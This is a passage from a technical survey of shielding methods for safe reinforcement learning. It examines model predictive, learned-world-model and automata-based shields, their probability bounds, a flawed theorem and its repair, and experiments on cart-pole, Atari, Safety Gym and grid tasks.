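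The equilibrium policy does need a proof, because the simulation stops once it reaches an invariant state. The proof is easy for a car at rest but harder for a pole balanced on a moving cart, a standard test problem in control. The upright pole is in equilibrium, but the slightest push topples it. Bastani uses a linear-quadratic regulator here, a standard controller that corrects small deviations in proportion to their size. This controller comes with a function $V(x)$ that measures how far state $x$ is from equilibrium. The task is to find a limit $c$ such that

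$$V(x')\le V(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } V(x)\le c,$$

where $x'$ is the state one step after $x$ under this controller. A robot that starts with $V(x)\le c$ can then never leave this region, and if the region contains only safe states, all of them are invariant.

An optimisation program looks for the largest such $c$. To keep the problem tractable, Bastani assumes that the equations of motion are polynomials and that flat boundaries enclose the safe states. The program then only has to show that certain polynomials are never negative, by writing them as sums of squares. The equations for the cart and pole are not polynomials, so Bastani approximates them with polynomials of degree five. The proof therefore does not cover the real system, though Bastani considers the approximation accurate enough in practice.

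In the experiment, a neural network learned to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of vertical. It trained on runs of 200 steps, and the shield simulated up to 100 steps of recovery. In new runs of 200 steps, the network kept the pole within the limit even without a shield and travelled further than the shielded agent. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the unshielded agent was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded agent was safe throughout. A third version, whose shield had an equilibrium policy but no recovery policy, was also safe but hardly moved, because the shield rejected every action that took it out of the small region around an equilibrium.

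### Random disturbances

A single simulation is not enough to establish that an action is safe if wind or an uneven road can push the agent off course. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) covers systems that follow known equations plus a random disturbance at each step, drawn from a known probability distribution. The backup policy first plans a path to an equilibrium, then recomputes its controls at every step to stay close to that path.

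To test whether a state is recoverable, the shield simulates the backup policy many times with different random disturbances. For each time step, it draws a box around the planned position that is large enough to contain the positions from all the simulations. The boxes form a tube around the planned path. The state passes if the tube contains only safe states and the last box lies within the invariant states. For example, if simulated cars stopped up to 0.7 metres beyond the planned point, the shield would require at least 0.7 metres of free space beyond that point.

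The tube can miss rare disturbances. Li and Bastani prove that each box contains the true position with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the number of simulations $M$ satisfies

$$M\ge\frac{n\log\frac{2eM}{n}+\log\frac{4}{\delta}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of quantities that describe the state, $e$ is Euler's number, and $\delta$ is the probability that the simulations are so unrepresentative that the box is too small. This $\delta$ is unrelated to the $\delta$-shield. For a recovery of $T$ steps, both error probabilities are multiplied by $T+1$.

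With four state variables, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the formula requires about 700,000 simulations for each test. Li and Bastani used 1,500 in their experiments. With $\delta=0.01$, 1,500 simulations guarantee only an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.16 per step, so for a recovery of more than six steps the bound on the total error exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Li and Bastani note that the method is safer in practice than the bounds suggest.

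When disturbances are random, the guarantee doesn't cover an unlimited period of operation, even with enough simulations. Each step carries a small probability of error, and these probabilities add up, whereas in the deterministic case the agent always moves from one recoverable state to another. Li and Bastani point out that no method could do better under their assumptions, since a very large disturbance can occur at any time.

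The simulations were also too slow to run at every step, so Li and Bastani computed the tube once, from a fixed starting state, and reused it everywhere. They estimated the invariant states from long simulations instead of proving that the agent stays within them. Both shortcuts invalidate the formal guarantee. Even with them, Li and Bastani describe the method as too slow for production systems.

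They tested it on the cart and pole and on two simulated particles that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. One particle could accelerate in any direction, and the other had to steer like a car. The method kept the agent safe in all runs, which covered 50 scenarios with three random seeds each. The learned policies were often unsafe without a shield, and Bastani's original shield, which ignores the disturbances, made them only slightly safer. The method reduced performance most for the particle that steered like a car, whose chance of reaching the goal fell by about 20%.

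Li and Bastani also tried a backup policy based on a linear approximation of the equations of motion. It was just as safe, but it could bring the pole upright from fewer positions, so the shield intervened more often. The agents performed much worse with this policy, except for the particle with free movement, whose equations are already linear.

### Planning the recovery

A backup policy designed only for safety can keep an agent from its goal. If a robot heads for a target behind an obstacle, a braking policy stops it in front of the obstacle. The agent then proposes the same move, and the shield rejects it again. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss as *recovery regret*. In each state where the shield intervenes, this is the difference between the best return the agent could still achieve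 and the return it can achieve after taking the backup action. The overall figure is an average weighted towards states the agent visits often.

Banerjee and colleagues keep Bastani's test but change what happens when an action fails it. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n),$$

on the condition that every state along the way is recoverable. The sum is the reward over the next $n$ steps. The last term is the agent's own estimate of the value of everything after that, so even a short plan takes a distant goal into account. The shield executes the first action of the plan. If the agent's next proposal also fails the test, the planner starts again from the new state.

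The agent stays safe even if the planner is unreliable, because the planner only chooses among actions that lead to recoverable states, so Bastani's induction still applies. If the planner finds no plan, the shield falls back on the ordinary backup policy. The braking policy still determines which states count as recoverable, but the robot can now steer around the obstacle instead of braking, as long as it could stop at every point on the way.

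Banerjee and colleagues prove that recovery regret shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$ as the planning horizon $n$ grows, if the planner has unlimited time to search. The guarantee is weak for short plans. With a discount factor of 0.99, a five-step horizon reduces the bound by only about 5%.

The agent also learns from the planner. Whenever the shield rejects an action, the training program records that action with a large penalty, and the planner's action with the reward it earned. Over time, the agent learns to propose actions like the planner's and needs the shield less often.

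The experiments covered 13 tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles. In the gate tasks, the goal lies inside one or two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. One type of robot could accelerate in any direction, and the other drove on two independently powered wheels. The table compares Bastani's fixed backup policy with a planner that looks five steps ahead. Each figure is an average over five training runs, and the return is measured over the last ten test episodes.

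| Task and robot | Interventions per episode, fixed and planned | Return, fixed and planned |
|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free movement | 144.1 and 9.3 | −1.3 and 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 and 105.2 | 6.3 and 7.4 |
| One gate, free movement | 0.2 and 0.1 | 11.6 and 11.6 |
| Two thick gates, free movement | 239.8 and 24.2 | −0.9 and 13.0 |
| Two thick gates, two wheels | 106.2 and 18.4 | 8.5 and 13.0 |

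For the eight tasks with moving obstacles, Banerjee and colleagues report an average of 24.7 interventions per episode with the planner and 124.1 without it. But their results for the individual tasks average 21.3 and 90.4, which fits the 76% reduction they report elsewhere. Both sets of averages show that the planner clearly helped, though mainly in the difficult tasks. In the five tasks without moving obstacles, neither version needed the shield by the end of training.

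With the fixed backup policy, the number of interventions often rose during training. As the agent explored less and headed more directly for the goal, the shield repeatedly pushed it back from the gate. By the end of training, most agents with this policy couldn't get past the first of the two thick gates when they moved freely. With the planner, agents got through the first gate early in training, although their poor value estimates often left them wandering inside it. Those estimates improved with experience, which improved the plans.

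Each time the shield intervened, planning took 0.4 seconds and examined about 1,000 states. Banerjee and colleagues expect that a faster programming language and several processor cores would shorten the planning time considerably. A thorough search still grows exponentially with the planning horizon. In one of the gate tasks, a planner with a shorter horizon eventually reached the same performance, but a one-step horizon did not work. Like Bastani's original method, this one requires an exact, deterministic model.

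The predictive shield that Jin and colleagues presented in November 2025 also uses simulation to choose a better replacement action, but it intervenes earlier. A shield that waits until the last moment can leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the safe region or stuck there. Jin and colleagues therefore check whether the agent's policy stays safe for the next $N$ steps. The agent learns by Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also practises on simulated experience from a model of the environment. If the check fails, the shield proceeds as follows:

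1. It copies the agent's value estimates for all states within $N+1$ steps of the current one.
2. It picks a random state and action within $N$ steps. If the action is unsafe, a fallback controller replaces it.
3. It looks up the result in the model and updates the copied estimates as in ordinary Q-learning.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, it chooses an action based on the updated copy.
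5. It checks this action once more and replaces it if it is unsafe.

The safety guarantee depends only on the last step and on the fallback controller, so an error in the simulated rewards can lead the agent on a detour but not into an unsafe state. The designer has to supply the fallback controller and the set of states in which it works. Jin and colleagues do not construct this controller, but a safety game like the one for the water tank could provide it.

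By practising in simulation, the agent learns how the shield will affect its plans. Suppose an obstacle has moved since training and now blocks the usual route. An ordinary shield would stop the agent in front of the obstacle each time, and the agent would need many more training steps to learn another route. With the predictive shield, the agent learns in simulation that the old route no longer earns the expected reward, and turns off before it reaches the obstacle.

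Jin and colleagues argue that the copied estimates converge to the best values achievable with the shield if the model is complete, $N$ is large enough to cover all reachable states, and the environment does not change while the agent operates. In practice $N$ is smaller, which saves computation but makes the agent short-sighted. The environment must stay fixed because the shield checks future states against the current safety rules and cannot predict how obstacles will move.

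## Simulating actions in a learned world model

An agent that explores an unfamiliar building or receives only camera images has no exact simulator, but a shield can simulate the agent's actions in a learned world model. Someone still has to label the states the agent visits as safe or unsafe. The shield only estimates the risk of an action, and the estimate can be wrong because the shield simulates too few futures or because the world model is inaccurate.

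### From latent shielding to approximate model-based shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* describes building an abstraction by hand as one of the most time-consuming and error-prone parts of shielding. Latent shielding learns the abstraction instead. The shield runs the agent's policy forward in the world model, and a learned classifier labels each imagined state as safe or unsafe. Simulating these compressed states takes so little computation that the shield can look 15 steps ahead during training, compared with five steps for bounded prescience shielding.

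Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, kept the simulation but replaced the classifier with a network that predicts a numerical cost. This network can spread its uncertainty about a violation over several consecutive states. They also trained a separate *safe policy* to take over when the shield intervenes, and added *safety critics*, networks that estimate the cost of what happens after the simulation ends. With these changes, the agent no longer needed extra penalties for unsafe behaviour or a schedule for phasing in the shield.

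*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by the same authors later in 2023, generalises the algorithm to other kinds of learned model. Its implementation uses DreamerV3, a learning system that trains its policy entirely on episodes simulated by its world model.

### How the shield learns and decides

DreamerV3 compresses each screen image and a memory of earlier images and actions into a latent state. One network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, without access to the next image. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode ends. Goodall and Belardinelli add a network that predicts the cost, which is 0 in a safe state and 10 in an unsafe one. In Seaquest, for example, a state is unsafe if the submarine is hit, runs out of oxygen or surfaces without a diver.

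Training repeats five steps:

1. Update the world model, including its cost predictions, on stored experience from the real environment.
2. Train the *task policy*, which pursues the reward, on imagined episodes of 15 steps.
3. Train two safety critics to estimate the future cost of following the task policy.
4. Train the safe policy on imagined episodes to minimise cost, ignoring reward.
5. Act in the real environment with the shield on, and store the new experience with its safety labels.

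When the task policy proposes an action in the fifth step, the shield simulates 512 futures from the current latent state. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the task policy for up to 15 steps. The futures differ because the world model's predictions and the policy's actions are both sampled randomly. The shield executes the action if at least 99% of the futures count as safe, which allows at most five failures. Otherwise the safe policy chooses the action.

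A future counts as safe if its total discounted cost stays below

$$\gamma^{T-1}C=0.997^{29}\times10\approx9.17,$$

where $C=10$ is the cost of a violation, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T=30$ is the number of steps the shield is meant to cover. A violation at step 30 costs exactly this much, and an earlier one costs more. A future that stays below the limit therefore contains no violation in its first 30 steps, provided that the cost predictions are correct.

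Approximate model-based shielding simulates the task policy, whereas Bastani's shield simulates the backup policy after the first action. It therefore never checks whether the safe policy could prevent an accident, and *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) claims safety after an intervention only if the safe policy has converged.

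### What the safety critics add

The shield is supposed to look 30 steps ahead, but the simulation covers only 15 because the model's errors accumulate. The safety critics cover the remaining steps. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot in a grid where a conveyor belt ends in a vat of acid. A robot that looks two cells ahead steps onto the belt because the acid is still out of range, and then it cannot escape. A critic can learn from earlier episodes that the belt itself is dangerous, so the shield can reject the step without simulating the whole ride.

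The shield adds the critics' estimate for the last imagined state to the cost of the simulated steps. It uses the lower of the two critics' estimates because a single critic tends to overestimate the cost, which makes the shield too strict. The critics also treat every violation as the end of the episode. Without this rule, two violations in the distant future could together exceed the limit and make the shield reject a future that is safe for 30 steps.

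However, a critic estimates an average cost, and the test compares that average with a limit close to the full cost of a violation. If the simulated steps have zero cost, the test treats the future as unsafe only when the critics' estimate reaches 9.17 out of 10, which requires a violation probability of at least 92%. A state with an even chance of an accident after step 15 would pass. The critics therefore help only with accidents that are already almost unavoidable, like the ride into the acid. The shield can detect other dangers only once they are within the 15 simulated steps, when it may be too late to avoid them.

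The world model's errors also affect the critics, because the critics learn from imagined episodes. If the model underestimates a danger, the critics can underestimate it too.

### Error from too few simulations

Each simulated future either contains a violation or doesn't, so estimating the risk resembles estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Let $p$ be the probability of a violation in the world model and $\hat p$ the share of violations among $m$ independent futures. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of independent trials, gives

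$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the right-hand side may be at most $\delta$, solving for $m$ gives the number of futures required:

$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Simulating 185 futures is enough to estimate the true value to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, because $\ln(40)/0.02\approx184.4$. This number does not depend on the number of states or the horizon, so an environment with camera images needs no more futures than a small grid.

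With 512 futures, the same formula guarantees an error of at most 0.06, which seems far too coarse for a test that allows 1% of futures to fail. But Hoeffding's inequality covers every possible value of $p$ and is loose when violations are rare. The binomial distribution gives the probability that at most five of 512 futures fail:

| Risk in the world model | Probability that the action passes |
|---|---|
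| 0.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 2% | 6% |
| 3% | 0.2% |

512 futures distinguish a risk of 0.5% from one of 3% quite reliably, but smaller risks take more futures to rule out. If the risk is 0.1%, all $m$ futures are free of violations with probability $0.999^m$, which falls below 5% only at $m=2{,}995$. A shield that has to exclude risks above 0.1% at 95% confidence therefore needs about 3,000 futures without a violation. If all 512 futures are safe, the true risk could still be almost 0.6% at the same confidence level.

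Faster hardware can reduce this error by letting the shield simulate more futures. But the shield measures risk in the world model, and that may differ from the real risk however many futures it simulates.

### Error from an inaccurate model

The usual measure of a model's error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to the same event. For example, if the true chance of an accident in the next step is 3% and the model predicts 2%, the distance is at least 0.01.

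Suppose the distance is at most $\alpha$ in every state. One can then pair a real run with an imagined run so that, as long as both are in the same state, they move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. After $n$ steps they are still identical with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^n$, and identical runs either both contain a violation or both don't. The real risk $p_{\text{real}}$ and the model's risk $p_{\text{model}}$ therefore satisfy

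$$|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{model}}|\le 1-(1-\alpha)^n\le n\alpha.$$

This worst case can occur. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal accident at every step, and its world model predicts no accidents at all, then the model's 20-step risk is 0 while the real risk is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx0.18.$$

The table shows how much the risk can shift for other errors and horizons.

| Error per step | 15 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
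|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.095 |
| 0.003 | 0.044 | 0.058 | 0.086 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

In a learned model, a longer horizon therefore not only costs more computation but also makes the risk estimate less reliable.

### What the theorems require

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines both errors in one theorem. The estimated risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the real risk with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

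$$\alpha\le\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The proof splits $\varepsilon$ equally between sampling and the model, and it bounds the shift caused by the model by $\alpha n/2$. This bound is too small. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $n = 20$ it gives 0.10, but the shift in the fatal accident example is 0.18. The proof goes wrong by comparing the average time that real and imagined runs spend in each state, whereas the risk depends on whether a run ever becomes unsafe. In the example, 18% of real runs have an accident within 20 steps, but runs spend on average only 10% of their time in the unsafe state because many accidents happen late.

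The theorem holds if the permitted model error is halved to $\varepsilon/(2n)$. The 2024 version, which covers continuous states and actions, already has a condition this strict. It requires the model's error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of how much two distributions differ), to be at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$. By Pinsker's inequality, this keeps the total variation distance to at most $\varepsilon/(2n)$.

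In the experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 0.09, $\delta$ was 0.01 and the shield was meant to cover 30 steps. With these values, the original theorem allows a model error of 0.003 per step, and the repaired one allows 0.0015. The theorem also requires 1,309 futures, but the experiments used 512. Goodall and Belardinelli justify the smaller number with a bound that only covers overestimates of safety, which are the dangerous errors. The binomial calculation suggests that the small number of futures matters less than the model error.

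The condition on the model is much harder to meet. For environments with a finite number of states, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calculates how often the agent must try each action in a state before the observed frequencies are accurate enough:

$$\frac{|S|^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||S|}{\delta}.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. In a grid, $|S|$ can be replaced by 4, the number of cells the agent can reach in one step. Even then, with four actions, an error of 0.003 and $\delta=0.01$, the formula requires about 14 million tries of each action in each cell. By comparison, the Atari agents had 10 million interactions in total. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli derived a requirement that grows with $|S|$ instead of $|S|^2$, but still with the square of the horizon.

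### Whether neural world models meet the condition

This formula does not apply to DreamerV3, which does not count transitions. Goodall and Belardinelli offer an indirect argument instead. DreamerV3 has one network that infers the current latent state from the latest image and another that predicts it without the image, and training reduces the divergence between the two. The two authors prove that the divergence between predicted and actual latent states is an upper bound on the divergence between predicted and actual states of the environment. Training therefore reduces a quantity that must be small for the theorem to apply.

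This argument does not show that the theorem's condition holds. The proof assumes that the latent state retains all the information in the history about the environment's current state. If the network fails to encode a small projectile, for example, the two latent states can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Training reduces the average error on the experience collected so far, but the theorem requires a small error in every state. Errors are likely to be largest in states the agent has rarely visited, which include many of the dangerous ones because the shield keeps the agent away from them.

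Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition "quite strong" and expect it to hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently. They suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety might be enough. Other researchers have calculated how much data is needed for some simpler kinds of continuous model, but no such result covers DreamerV3. The two papers do not measure how far DreamerV3's predictions are from the real transition probabilities. The theorems establish what accuracy would be sufficient, but not that any of the tested agents had it, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

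### The Atari experiments of 2023

The first tests used DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, on two games with one training run each. Goodall and Belardinelli reported that the shield reduced violations from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504 in Assault but fell from 11,400 to 7,040 in Seaquest.

The larger study in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* covered five games, run on an emulator that repeated the previous action with probability 0.25. It compared the shielded agent with plain DreamerV3 and with a version that used an augmented Lagrangian, a method that adjusts a penalty for violations during training. The table gives total violations during training and the best score in any episode.

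| Game | Violations: plain, Lagrangian, shielded | Best score: plain, Lagrangian, shielded |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745; 16,802; 12,638 | 14,738; 19,832; 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499; 359,018; 66,248 | 24; 24; 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933; 174,217; 132,147 | 2,369; 2,365; 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476; 567,559; 10,936 | 97,000; 97,200; 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641; 64,679; 40,147 | 4,860; 1,940; 145,550 |

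The shielded agent had the fewest violations of the three in every game. It had 21% fewer than plain DreamerV3 in Enduro and 97% fewer in Kung-Fu Master, the smallest and largest reductions. In Enduro, a racing game in which the agent must not crash, two agents without a world model or shield crashed even less often. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to that game.

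Shielding didn't noticeably reduce the best score in any game, and in Seaquest the best score was about 30 times higher than without a shield. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to rules that match the goal of the game, since an agent that avoids being hit also survives longer. The scores are weak evidence, however, because each agent trained only once per game and the best score can come from a single lucky episode. The violation counts cover 10 million interactions, so they vary less by chance within a run, but a second run could still have produced different counts.

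The method is far from guaranteeing safety, since the shielded Seaquest agent still broke a rule about once every 250 interactions.

### The continuous-control experiments of 2024

Goodall and Belardinelli ran their next tests in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A vehicle with continuous controls has to reach a series of targets while avoiding hazards, using only camera images. Here safety and reward conflict, because the shortest route often leads through a hazard.

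The original method gave very uneven results in these tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the two policies fought for control. The task policy heads for the target through the hazard, the safe policy brakes, and the task policy then tries the same route again. It never learns to go around because it trains on imagined episodes without the shield. They tried three ways of informing it about safety:

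- The *penalty critic* subtracts the expected future cost from the expected reward when training the task policy.
- A method based on probabilistic logic shielding also gives less weight to the reward of actions that are less safe than the alternatives.
- A method based on counterexamples subtracts the cost as well, and largely ignores the reward in imagined episodes that contain a violation.

The baseline was DreamerV3 with the augmented Lagrangian. Each figure is the average of five training runs.

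| Task | Violations: penalty critic, logic, counterexamples, Lagrangian | Return: penalty critic, logic, counterexamples, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vehicle, hazards | 9,354; 13,937; 10,766; 24,996 | 17.3; 17.8; 18.2; 19.2 |
| Simple vehicle, larger area with vases | 29,720; 30,673; 30,839; 52,157 | 10.6; 10.3; 9.2; 15.8 |
| Two-wheeled car, hazards | 11,423; 13,236; 14,500; 28,639 | 8.9; 5.9; 6.0; 11.2 |

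All three versions had 41% to 63% fewer violations than the baseline but earned less reward. The version with the penalty critic earned about 10% less in the easiest task and a third less in the task with vases. Part of the difference comes from slower learning, since agents in the task with vases were still improving when training stopped after 1.5 million frames.

In a longer run of 10 million frames on the easiest task, the agent with the penalty critic became unstable and ended with a return of 16.6. The other two agents reached 19.5 and 18.7, close to the baseline's 19.7. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained with the new methods but without a shield, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction in violations is due to the shield.

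### Why violations happen early in training

Unlike a shield computed from a correct abstraction, approximate model-based shielding cannot protect an agent at the start of training, because the world model, cost predictor, critics and safe policy are all untrained. Training begins with random episodes. The cost predictor learns to recognise violations only from labelled examples, so the agent usually has to commit some first. Even when the shield correctly rejects an action, an untrained safe policy may choose one that is just as dangerous.

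*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that there are few guarantees in this phase. It suggests starting with recorded data or expert demonstrations to give the components some training before the agent acts. The data would need to include accidents or near misses, perhaps from a simulator, since records of flawless driving contain no crashes. If a reliable backup policy is already known, such as braking in a car, designers can also use it instead of the learned one. This removes one source of early failures, but the shield still has to detect when to brake.

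Goodall and Belardinelli also argue that agents with a world model need less real experience, so they should commit fewer violations while learning. That may shorten the early phase, but accidents can still happen during it. If a single accident is unacceptable, the early phase has to take place in a simulator.

A poor shield can also mislead the task policy. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli describe how an early shield may let through an unsafe action that earns a high reward. The task policy then keeps proposing that action after the shield has learned to reject it. *RECREG* therefore sets the value of a rejected action to zero. If rewards are never negative, the policy then has no reason to prefer that action to a permitted one.

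### Successors

Like Bastani's shield, *RECREG* also simulates the safe policy instead of the task policy after the proposed action. An action passes if the safe policy could still keep the risk below a threshold afterwards. The shield therefore no longer blocks an action just because the task policy would make a mistake later. This change also restores a step-by-step safety argument. If the thresholds of all steps add up to at most $\varepsilon$ and the shield estimates every risk correctly, the probability of ever breaking a rule is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the task policy proposes.

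Checking such thresholds by sampling takes many simulations. A limit of 1% for an episode of 1,000 steps leaves 0.001% per step if the risk is divided equally. To rule out a greater risk at 95% confidence, the shield would need to sample about 300,000 futures at every step and find no violations. Designers can choose looser thresholds by experiment, but Goodall and Belardinelli note that this loses the formal guarantee.

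The version of *RECREG* for neural networks again uses DreamerV3. Experiments on Seaquest compared it with approximate model-based shielding and the augmented Lagrangian, this time with five runs per agent. One set of rules resembled the earlier one, and the other required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so the model had to keep track of when that happened. With both, *RECREG* earned the highest return and had a low violation rate. Under the first set, however, plain DreamerV3 also had few violations, because good play mostly follows those rules. The safety guarantee still depends on an accurate world model, as it did in 2023.

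*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the neural world model with Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, so a shield can be more cautious where data is scarce. However, Goodall and Belardinelli noted in 2023 that Gaussian processes work poorly on inputs with many dimensions, such as images. If the environment has few enough states to list, a program can estimate the transition probabilities directly and compute a shield from them, as Brorholt and colleagues do.

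*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no complete model of the environment. The agent chooses among *options*, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction. A critic learns from one-step safety estimates to predict the probability that a whole option will finish safely. In navigation tasks in the simulated city LogiCity, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checked single steps, and the agents performed the tasks equally well. Because the method does not simulate futures, prediction errors do not build up from step to step, but the critic's estimate can still be wrong, and simulating more futures cannot correct it.

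## Learning a model from data and then computing the shield

With a neural world model, a shield can only sample possible futures. If a program instead learns an explicit model, with a list of states and a probability for each transition, it can compute the risk of every action exactly, as it would with a model written by an engineer. These risks are exact only for the learned model, so the shield's safety in the real environment depends on how far the learned probabilities can be from the true ones and on how the agent collected its data.

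### Learning an automaton from recorded episodes

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* starts with very little prior knowledge. The designer supplies the safety rule and an observation function, which reduces each state to the features relevant to safety. Nobody has to list the states of the safety model or the possible transitions. In the experiments, an agent crosses a grid with pits and slippery tiles. The observation function keeps the type of ground on the agent's tile and the directions in which a pit lies next to it, but drops the coordinates. The method repeats four steps:

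1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes under the current shield. The first shield allows everything.
2. The program removes the rewards from the recorded episodes and applies the observation function. This leaves *traces*, in which observations and actions alternate.
3. An algorithm called IOALERGIA builds a Markov decision process from all the traces collected so far.
4. The program computes a new shield from this model.

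IOALERGIA first arranges the traces in a tree. Traces with the same beginning share a branch, and each branch records how many traces follow it. The tree only describes past episodes, so the algorithm generalises by merging nodes whose futures do not differ significantly. Suppose the agent moved right 40 times at one node and fell into a pit 10 times, and moved right 20 times at another node and fell 6 times. The rates of 25% and 30% are close for such small counts. If the nodes' other outcomes are also similar, the algorithm merges them into one state, where the estimated risk of moving right is 16/60, or about 27%.

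During an episode, the shield tracks the agent's state in the learned model by following the transition that matches each new observation. It allows an action if that action's probability of avoiding pits over the next two steps is at least 95% of the safest action's probability.

The model contains no information about actions that the agent has never tried in a state. During training, the program assumes that such an action leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can try it. For the final shield, the program assumes that the action breaks the rule, but making this assumption from the start would prevent exploration. The agent therefore has to fall into some pits before the shield can block the actions that lead there, as *Automata Learning meets Shielding* acknowledges. The learned model approaches the true one only with unlimited data, and a finite amount gives no bound on the number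 of violations.

The experiments covered three grid layouts in eight sizes, with 30 runs each. In the fourth-smallest version of a layout where the route passes close to pits, both shielded and unshielded agents consistently fell into pits at first. The shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest versions, the unshielded agents did not reach the goal reliably even after 30,000 episodes. Violations fell as the agents learned to reach the goal. In another layout, where the pits probably lay further from the best paths, the shield made hardly any difference.

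In the third layout, shielding helped only when the learned model had fewer states than the grid had tiles. In the smallest grids of this layout, the model had slightly more states than the grid had tiles. When several tiles can produce the same observation, the algorithm needs extra states to tell them apart by what happened before.

In 2022, Waga and colleagues also learned automata during training and built shields from them, a method they call dynamic shielding for black-box environments. According to *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, the main difference is that Waga and colleagues assume a deterministic environment, where a single try shows what an action does in a given state. On a slippery tile, the same action can have several outcomes, and a shield that tolerates some risk needs to know how often each one occurs.

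### From a count to a confidence interval

In the merging example, the true risk of moving right could easily be higher than 27%, since the agent tried it only 60 times. A shield can allow for this by using the upper end of a confidence interval. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the Clopper–Pearson interval. If $k$ of $n$ tries led to a particular state, the upper end $u$ is the solution of

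$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If the true probability were $u$, a count of $k$ or less would occur with probability $\tau/2$. The lower end is defined the same way, using counts of $k$ or more. The interval misses the true probability in at most a fraction $\tau$ of samples.

The drone in cell 4A still drifts into a building with probability 0.05 when it heads north, but now nobody knows this number. The table shows the case where exactly 5% of the tries end in a crash. Since a shield relies on all its intervals being correct at once, the last column divides the permitted error of 5% among 1,000 unknown transitions, which gives $\tau=0.00005$ for each.

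| Tries | Crashes | Upper end, 95% confidence in this interval | Upper end, 95% confidence in 1,000 intervals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 24.9% | 49.4% |
| 100 | 5 | 11.3% | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Suppose the shield may allow a risk of at most 10% in the next step. A shield that uses the observed share of 5% allows the drone to head north after 20 tries. A shield that uses the upper end of the interval still blocks the action after 100 tries and allows it after 1,000. Requiring confidence in all the intervals together makes the shield considerably stricter when data is scarce, but has little effect after 10,000 tries.

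### Shielding against the worst probabilities in the intervals

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, computes a shield from such intervals. The result is a *robust* Markov decision process, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the intervals. The program computes an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the unavoidable risk in each state. This bound is 1 in states where the rule is already broken, and elsewhere it satisfies

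$$\beta(s)\;\ge\;\min_a\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,\beta(s').$$

Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains all probability distributions that fit the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$. The agent picks the action with the smallest risk, and the adversary picks the worst distribution for that action.

The shield works like the risk-budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, except that it uses the worst-case probabilities in the intervals to compute the average budget of the next states.

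If every interval contains the true probability, every policy that the shield permits breaks the rule with probability at most $p$. With the settings in the experiments, this condition holds with 95% confidence. The guarantee applies from the agent's first training step, because the program collects its data before training starts. As the number of samples grows, the intervals shrink, and the best reward available under the shield approaches that of the best safe policy. The 95% confidence applies to the sample as a whole, so if the sample is unrepresentative, the shield may allow too much risk for as long as it is in use.

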